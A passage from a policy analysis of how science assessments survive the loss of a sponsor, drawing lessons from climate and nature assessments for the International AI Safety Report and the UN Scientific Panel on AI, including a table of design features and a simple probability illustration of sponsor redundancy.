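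It also kept the most respected part of the federal process, a review of the draft by a committee of the National Academies, which the government had already planned. The Resources Legacy Fund sponsored the review. The committee considered, among other things, whether the draft reflected the scientific literature accurately and whether its evidence supported the key messages. A report needs outside review more when it no longer comes from a government, because readers who distrust its donors or authors have little other basis for judging it.

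The team has had more trouble replacing the federal government as a reader. It approached state governments, museums, zoos and hospitals, and presented the draft at public events around the country. *Researchers take ex-federal science to states, museums and poetry books* describes one event in San Diego where the audience wrote comments on sticky notes and cards. Levin and his deputy objected when their work was called political, because they wanted to persuade Trump's supporters too. These efforts may give the report more readers than a federal document would have had. But a museum cannot change how federal agencies manage land or wildlife, and there is no clear sign yet that any state has based a policy on the draft.

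### The IPCC after the American withdrawal

The United States began to pull back from the IPCC nearly a year before it announced its withdrawal in January 2026. In February 2025 the administration reportedly kept American scientists out of a planning meeting for the panel's seventh assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also removed NASA's chief scientist as co-chair of the working group on reducing emissions. At the time, the federal programme that produces the National Climate Assessment was losing staff. That programme had managed the nomination of American authors for the IPCC and collected federal agencies' comments on its drafts.

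American scientists could still be nominated to the IPCC after their government left. By April 2025, the U.S. Academic Alliance for the IPCC, a group of universities hosted by AGU, had called for American experts to put themselves forward as authors and review editors. It could do this because the IPCC accepts nominations from its observer organisations, which include universities, as well as from governments.

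The alliance can nominate experts, but it cannot join the governments that approve the panel's summaries or give an official American response to a draft. Federal scientists may also find it harder to take part than their university colleagues, whose employers support the arrangement.

The IPCC has lost funding before. Its trust fund pays for meetings and for experts from poorer countries to attend them. Governments contribute voluntarily, and the United States has historically been the largest donor. When the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017, President Macron promised that the panel would have enough money, and other European governments, including Britain's, gave more. At the time, the United States was still a member that might soon resume its payments, and it later did. To return now, it would have to rejoin as well as pay, so the other donors may need to give more for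 longer.

The seventh assessment is not finished, so it is too early to tell how governments will use it. The remaining members will still approve its summaries line by line and can continue to cite them in climate negotiations, but the United States has given up its chance to object to the wording.

### The Global Environment Outlook without a summary

Governments can damage an assessment more by continuing to take part than by leaving. The UN Environment Programme's Global Environment Outlook covers climate, biodiversity, land and pollution. Scientists write the full report, and governments then negotiate a shorter summary for policymakers. In 2025, governments failed to agree on the summary for the seventh edition, with fossil fuels and plastics among the subjects in dispute.

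The scientists' report still came out that December, because the rules treated it separately from the summary and a deadlock over the summary could not block it. Releasing it did not require new staff, new money or another round of talks.

Nothing has really replaced the summary. Scientists can write a short version themselves, and it may well be clearer than a negotiated one. But a diplomat could have quoted an agreed summary to another government as something both had accepted, which a summary written by scientists alone does not allow. Without an agreed summary, an assessment of this kind loses some of its value in negotiations, though the science is as good as it was. Officials can still use the full report, but its influence on their decisions will be hard to trace.

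Governments do not approve the text of the International AI Safety Report, so it avoids this kind of deadlock, but it has never had the agreed wording that the Outlook lost.

### What carries over to AI

The American decision not to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report resembles what happened to the Outlook more than what happened to the two national assessments. The scientists published on time but lost a government's agreement. If Britain left, the report would be much like the nature assessment in January 2025, with willing authors but no secretariat. Its backers could probably find the money, since the Nature Record raised several times what Britain is known to have spent on contracts for the second edition.

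They would have less time, however. A 14-month gap does limited harm to a report on forests and rivers, because most of what the authors knew in 2025 was still true in 2026. Over the same gap, the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle would double two to three and a half times at the rate the UN Scientific Panel reported. If an AI assessment stopped for that long, its authors would have to rewrite much of their account of what the technology can do. A small group might avoid this by continuing to publish short updates like those of autumn 2025 while it looked for funds, if it kept its experienced staff.

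The specialists who wrote the nature assessment could carry on partly because they were unpaid. Some of those who write the AI report are paid through Britain's contract with Mila and might have to find other work if it ended. The UN panel's experts could keep meeting online, but without UN staff they would have to organise the reviews and translation themselves.

AI assessments have fewer governments to rely on if a sponsor leaves. Several countries already paid into the IPCC's trust fund and could give more, whereas Britain is the only government known to have contracted and paid for the AI report. Another country would have to agree on terms and set up a contract before it could help. This is a reason to find a second donor while Britain is still paying, even if the contribution is small.

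A new assessment is also at a disadvantage, though not in every respect. The IPCC dates from 1988, and American universities already had scientists who knew its procedures when their government pulled back, which largely explains how they organised a substitute in about two months. The AI report has had only two full editions, and few ministries are likely to have built it into their routines. But the nature assessment had never published an edition, and its writers still finished a draft. A new assessment can apparently keep its writers' loyalty, but it has had less time to gain readers who would demand its return.

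Access to evidence is the biggest difference. Climate and nature researchers rely heavily on public funding, and the US government reported spending about $4 billion on global change research in the 2023 financial year. Cuts to that research would eventually weaken any assessment, but independent authors can read the existing studies and data as easily as federal ones can. In AI, a group funded by foundations could not make companies share what they know about their newest models, but neither AI assessment can do that today. The more likely loss is therefore some of the developers' help with correcting drafts.

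The climate case, unlike the other three, also suggests a danger that a sponsor will return, keep the official name and appoint new people. Britain could do this to the AI report more easily than the United States did it to the National Climate Assessment, since ministers appoint the chair and no law sets out what the report must contain. There is no sign that any British minister wants to do this. If one did, Bengio's team could republish the earlier editions and continue under another name, but other governments would have to decide which report to send their experts to.

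## Design features that help an assessment outlast a sponsor

An AI assessment could not easily withstand a 14-month gap like the one the US nature assessment survived, so its organisers need to decide in advance what happens if a sponsor leaves. Ten design features can help, and the table shows which of them the two AI assessments have.

| Feature | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
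|---|---|---|
| Mandate from many states | Partly: many backed it, Britain runs it | Yes |
| Fixed terms | About a year, for the chair | Three years, for all members |
| Experts in a personal capacity | Writers yes, government nominees no | Yes |
| Editorial control without government approval | Yes, held by the chair | Yes, held by the members |
| Several funders or a reserve | None known | Open to many donors, no known reserve |
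| Secretariat split between institutions | AISI and Mila | Staff from across the UN system |
| Open licence | Yes | Not required by the resolution |
| Scope and name that fit changing priorities | Narrow scope, "Safety" in the name | Broad scope, neutral name |
| Short updates between editions | Two in 2025 | First one in September 2026 |
| Named successor | None | None |

### Authority and people

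One government that changes its mind cannot end an assessment mandated by many states. In the February 2026 vote on the UN panel's members, 117 states voted in favor, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The supporters would still have won if all 72 states that recorded no vote had voted against too.

Having so many backers makes it harder to agree on details. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution because it was expedient. The experts then had to work out their own procedures while writing their first report. A broad mandate also does not make any particular country responsible for paying. By contrast, 28 countries and the European Union supported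 the idea of the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, but only Britain took on the work.

Fixed terms protect appointees from a change of government, and the UN panel's three-year terms do this better than the one-year appointment of the report's chair. But all 40 of the panel's terms end on 11 February 2029, and the UN General Assembly did not specify whether members may serve again. If the next appointments are late, the panel will have no members until they are made. Replacing a third of the members each year would prevent that, but it would mean an annual vote at which the United States could repeat its objection. Replacing half of them every two years might be a reasonable compromise.

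Experts who serve in a personal capacity keep their seats when their government loses interest, as the panel's two Americans did. The Assembly's vote on the list as a whole, reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, also helped. Ukraine objected to one Russian expert and abstained on all 40. However, these experts cannot commit their governments to anything or bring them confidential evidence. Oweke also doubts that the panel can fully shield four members from their main employers, which are large American technology companies. Some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

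Giving editors final say, without government approval, protects an assessment's text and publication date, which is why the United States' refusal to endorse the report in February 2026 did not delay it. The drawback is that a government that dislikes a finding can ignore it without contradicting anything it has agreed to.

### Money, staff and text

Having several funders or keeping a reserve can guard against a loss of money. A second funder can choose whether to pay more when the first one leaves, while a reserve is available automatically and gives the organisers time to look for another funder. Britain's known contracts for the second edition came to about £783,000, so a reserve of that size would cover the outside work on one more edition, though not AISI's staff. Another institution would have to hold the money, because a reserve in a ministry's own accounts would not protect the assessment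 if that ministry withdrew its support.

Outside money can also damage an assessment's reputation. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Philanthropic money can raise much the same doubts as company money, because in AI the same people have often supplied both, though such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding. Governments with no leading AI company are probably the safest additional funders. Pouget and colleagues suggest mixing governments and philanthropies, so that a dispute with one funder does not endanger the whole project.

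Splitting a secretariat between institutions preserves some of its staff's experience if one institution withdraws. If Britain withdrew its nine people from the International AI Safety Report, the five at Mila would still know the writers, the reviewers and the production schedule. However, Britain's contract also paid for Mila's part of the work, which weakens this protection. Splitting the staff helps most when a different sponsor pays for each part. It also takes more coordination, and each institution can assume that the other is dealing with a problem.

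At the UN, governments spread the panel's staff across agencies for a different reason. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates as donor contributions shrink, and that member states did not want to give the panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office. They instead used a working group of many agencies, which they expected to provide administrative help without influencing the panel's reports. This arrangement makes it hard for any one agency to take over the panel, but it also leaves no agency with a strong reason to defend the panel when budgets fall.

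The International AI Safety Report is openly licensed, so anyone may republish it, and a British government could not make it disappear by taking down a website. Other governments already help to circulate it. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a page on its own website, presents the report's November 2025 update and names the Australians who contributed, and a similar page covers the 2026 edition. An open licence costs almost nothing, but it also lets critics publish altered versions.

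A licence cannot keep the text current, though. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. An old copy would soon badly mislead readers about what the technology can do.

### Scope, timing and succession

A flexible scope and name can help an assessment keep its audience when priorities change. The International AI Safety Report was unlucky with its name. The shorter title it adopted in January 2025 made "Safety" more prominent just before its main sponsors stopped using the word.

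A different name probably would not have kept the United States involved. The network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name and kept its American member, but the United States voted against the UN panel, whose name never included the word. A neutral name probably helps when a government dislikes the vocabulary, but does little if the objection is to the institution itself. A broad scope attracts more countries but leaves less room for each subject. An assessment that changes its scope to please one sponsor may lose the trust of the others.

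Organisers can also keep the same subject but explain it in terms their readers already use. In its September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face incident, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Officials who have stopped talking about safety may still read a paper about AI agents that break into other organisations' systems.

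That brief also shows how short updates can help an assessment hold attention. The panel released it within months of the incident, as an "advance unedited version", while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. An annual report could not have come out while governments were still discussing the incident. If a sponsor leaves and the full report has to wait, a small team can also use updates to show that the assessment still exists. However, Oweke notes that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A serious mistake in a brief would damage the credibility of the annual reports too.

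Naming a successor in advance would help prevent a gap after a host leaves. Governments would agree which institution takes over, what triggers the transfer, and who pays for the first year. Neither assessment has such an agreement. The UK government's open-ended promise to keep running the report's secretariat is generous, but it lets other countries put off the awkward choice of a successor for as long as Britain keeps paying.

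Naming a successor might make it easier for Britain to leave, because it could leave without being blamed for ending the report. The choice could also start the political dispute that everyone has so far avoided, since the United States belongs to two of the three candidates. But governments could agree much more easily on a caretaker for a single edition than on a permanent home, and that would be enough to prevent a long gap.

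### An illustration with three sponsors

A simple calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how much the number of sponsors can matter. Suppose each sponsor renews its support each year with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the organisers replace any lapsed sponsor in time for the next year. The assessment ends if it lacks the sponsors it needs in any of five years.

- With one sponsor, the chance of lasting five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.
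- If the assessment needs all three of its sponsors, the chance of getting through one year is 0.8³, or 51%. Over five years it is 0.512⁵, or about 4%.
- If any one of three sponsors is enough, the assessment fails in a given year only if all three lapse, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance of lasting five years is 0.992⁵, or about 96%.

Adding sponsors therefore helps only if they can stand in for one another. If one government supplies the staff, another the money and a third the official audience, and nobody else can fill these roles, each new partner adds another way for the assessment to fail. The organisers also have to replace sponsors that leave. If they never did, the 96% would fall to about 70%.

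The weakest assumption is that sponsors lose interest independently of one another. Governments watch one another, and in early 2025 the American, French and British governments changed direction at about the same time. They shared a reason, because a government that sees its competitors rushing to build and adopt AI has less patience with caution. When this competition causes one sponsor to lose interest, the likely replacements may be losing interest too.

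To include this in the calculation, suppose each year has a 10% chance of a shared political change that makes every sponsor lapse at once. In other years, sponsors act independently and are slightly more likely to renew, so each sponsor's overall probability of renewing is still 0.8.

| Arrangement | Independent sponsors | With a 10% yearly chance of a shared change |
|---|---|---|
| One sponsor | 33% | 33% |
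| All three needed | 4% | 10% |
| Any one of three enough | 96% | 59% |
| Any one of three enough, plus a reserve for one missed year | Over 99% | 92% |

The risk that all sponsors change priorities at once cuts the benefit of having three interchangeable sponsors by more than half. Recruiting more would barely help, because even a hundred sponsors would lapse together in a year when that happened, and the chance of avoiding such a year five times in a row is 59%. A reserve does not depend on anyone's opinion at the time, so it raises the chance of continuing without a break to 92%, if governments are willing to pay again a year later.

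Since 2025, governments have changed their priorities together, but only one has withdrawn its support from the International AI Safety Report, and 29 still nominated experts for the second edition. Organisers can make an assessment more likely to survive such changes by choosing sponsors that want it for different reasons. A country that cannot test advanced models itself needs outside evidence both when its ministers are worried about safety and when they are eager to buy AI systems.

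### Three exits

The United States has already withheld its support from the report and voted against the panel's appointment, so it needs to take no further step to withdraw. Both assessments can continue indefinitely without US endorsement or test results, and the report can also continue without a US nominee.

No other country can replace the American endorsement. American academics and companies can still supply most of the knowledge, and AISI can do some of the testing if it keeps its access to American models. The United States could return to the report quickly by nominating someone, but CAISI, the agency best placed to supply that person, is struggling. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no head and that the White House was drawing it closer.

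If Britain stopped hosting, the report would lose most of its secretariat, its only known source of contract money, the authority that appoints its chair, and its daily contact with people who test new models. The UN panel would be largely unaffected. The report's writers could stay together, because the British government does not employ them. One of the second edition's two lead writers is independent, and the other works at Inria, a French research institute.

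Another willing country could replace the money within weeks. Canada could probably take over fastest, because Mila's part of the secretariat is already in Montréal. France or Switzerland, the next summit host, would also be plausible. It would take longer to persuade 28 other governments to send their nominees to a new host, and nobody could quickly rebuild the link to AISI's testers. A new edition would therefore probably be late, and its section on the newest models would be less detailed.

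A public British withdrawal currently looks unlikely. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how the country could use that position to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. A government with such ambitions would look foolish giving up its best-known international AI project. The presidency would also be a good time to agree on a successor. The report is more likely to lapse because nobody decides to renew it. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) found no renewal of Bengio's appointment after his last documented term ended on 31 March 2026.

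The third exit would be the General Assembly not renewing the UN panel in February 2029. The Assembly could also end the panel earlier, at its planned review, or the panel could lapse through delay. The first appointments came five and a half months after the resolution that created the panel, so the Secretary-General would need to start looking for new members by about August 2028 to avoid a gap.

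That job will fall to António Guterres's successor, who may care less about AI or want to avoid a quarrel with Washington over it. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres repeatedly called for guardrails on AI.

The main loss would be an assessment that every country helped create. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Guterres describing the panel's work as science "drawn from every region, and available to every government". Readers would also lose coverage of discrimination, privacy and the environment unless Bengio's team resumed covering them, which would require more writers and time.

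The 40 experts could continue as a private group, perhaps hosted by the International Science Council, but they would lose their right to brief the Assembly and probably some of their members. Many developing countries take part in the UN panel but have never had a nominee on the report's advisory panel, so neither a private group nor the report would fully replace the UN panel for those countries.

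### Two assessments, one chair

If either the British report or the UN panel's assessment ended, the other would remain, but both depend on Yoshua Bengio. DSIT gave him control of the British report's text and expected him to lead in promoting it to policymakers, at summits and in the media. He has also so far been the UN panel's main public voice on loss of control.

If the man who chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel fell ill or retired, both assessments would have to replace him at the same time. The risk is much greater for the report because it has no deputy chair, and the British rules do not specify what happens if the chair cannot continue. The UN panel has a second co-chair, and its members share control of the text.

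An attack on Bengio's reputation would also affect both. Kahl lists several of Bengio's other roles, including seats on the European Union's scientific panel for the AI Act and on the advisory board of AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research. The project granted up to £697,756 to Bengio's non-profit, LawZero. A minister told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing individual grants, but did not answer a question about how its members had declared their interests.

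Kahl raises these as questions for the institutions rather than allegations against Bengio, and that seems right. Each appointment makes sense by itself, and there is no evidence that his roles have influenced either assessment's findings. But a government that wanted to dismiss both assessments could use a single story about Bengio to do it. Publishing the declarations and any recusals would make such a story much less effective.

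Sharing a chair also has advantages. Bengio can prevent the two teams from duplicating each other's work, and his standing probably helps to attract writers and company reviewers. Britain could keep most of this benefit by appointing a deputy chair for the next edition, so that the report no longer depends on one person's health and calendar. Several strong candidates already know the report. Its senior advisers include two other Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and its lead writers, though less famous, have run the drafting.

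### Does insulation cost influence?

The main objection to several of these features is that they keep governments at a distance. Officials are more likely to use a report if they helped to choose its questions and argued over its wording. According to Oweke, too much government involvement damages the credibility of any body that links science and policy, but complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers.

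Pouget and colleagues cite the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, which scientists largely run without much negotiation between governments. Its findings on climate change are robust, but governments have been slow to act on them, and in 2024 they were still negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean after more than 20 years. However, the UN drew widely on the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government published in 2006, because of its quality and relevance, even though it had no formal link to the UN. Government involvement does not guarantee influence, as the American response to the first International AI Safety Report showed.

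*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a design that would have involved governments much more closely. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, which would approve the experts and the annual report. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council agreed to change it, and any state could record its dissent in a footnote. Morse, Trager and Lall expected states to publicise and use a report they had supported.

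Under these rules, 27 of the 40 states would have to agree to change a sentence, so neither the United States nor China could do it alone. The finished report would also need two-thirds approval, which means 14 states could block it. That is many more than the one country needed to delay an IPCC summary, but a bloc of governments could still reach that number.

The negotiators chose to put more distance between the panel and governments. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel, but wealthier countries strongly opposed it. The result should have appealed to the United States, which feared that authoritarian governments would influence the panel. The United States voted against the panel anyway, but the distance did protect the experts from US influence.

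A common reply to the objection is that two assessments can divide the work, as Pouget and colleagues proposed. Governments would help write the UN report, which would give it influence, while scientists would produce an independent report on advanced AI.

This is a good idea, but governments built something different. Scientists control the text of both assessments, so governments do not get the shared authorship that was supposed to secure their support. The two assessments differ mainly in scope, and even their scopes overlap. According to Xinhua, the UN panel warned policymakers in its preliminary report about the danger of waiting for clear evidence, which is almost the same dilemma Bengio's team had described five months earlier.

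Governments could have more influence without gaining a veto if they took part mainly at the beginning. In the UN-backed biodiversity assessments, member states help decide the objectives and outline of each report before the scientists write it. The AI assessments could adopt this step without the later one, in which member states approve the summaries. A ministry that had asked for an answer on cyberattacks would have a reason to read the chapter, but could not stop its publication if it disliked the answer. Governments might leave out uncomfortable subjects, so the experts would need the right to add some of their own.

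### When governments no longer want an assessment

There is also a case for letting an assessment end. Governments commission these reports to inform decisions, and a report that no official reads wastes its experts' time. Elected governments are entitled to change their priorities. Organisations also tend to find reasons to continue, and a guaranteed future could make an assessment's organisers complacent. On this view, the British report's one-year renewals are healthy because someone has to ask each time whether it is still worth doing.

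The argument would be stronger if governments agreed that they no longer wanted the assessments. One of 30 nominating countries dropped out of the British report, and two of 121 voting states opposed the UN panel's members. Ending either assessment because of so few dissenters would give one sponsor's preference more weight than everyone else's. Governments can also change their minds faster than anyone can rebuild a team, as the United States did about the dangers of AI between February and June 2026.

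An assessment should still be able to end if its users stop needing it, another body does the work better, or its experts can no longer get enough evidence to produce useful reports. Governments can decide this fairly at a scheduled review, after consulting the reports' users and allowing enough time to transfer the staff and records. The General Assembly has provided for such a review, but Britain has not set a date for a review of the International AI Safety Report.
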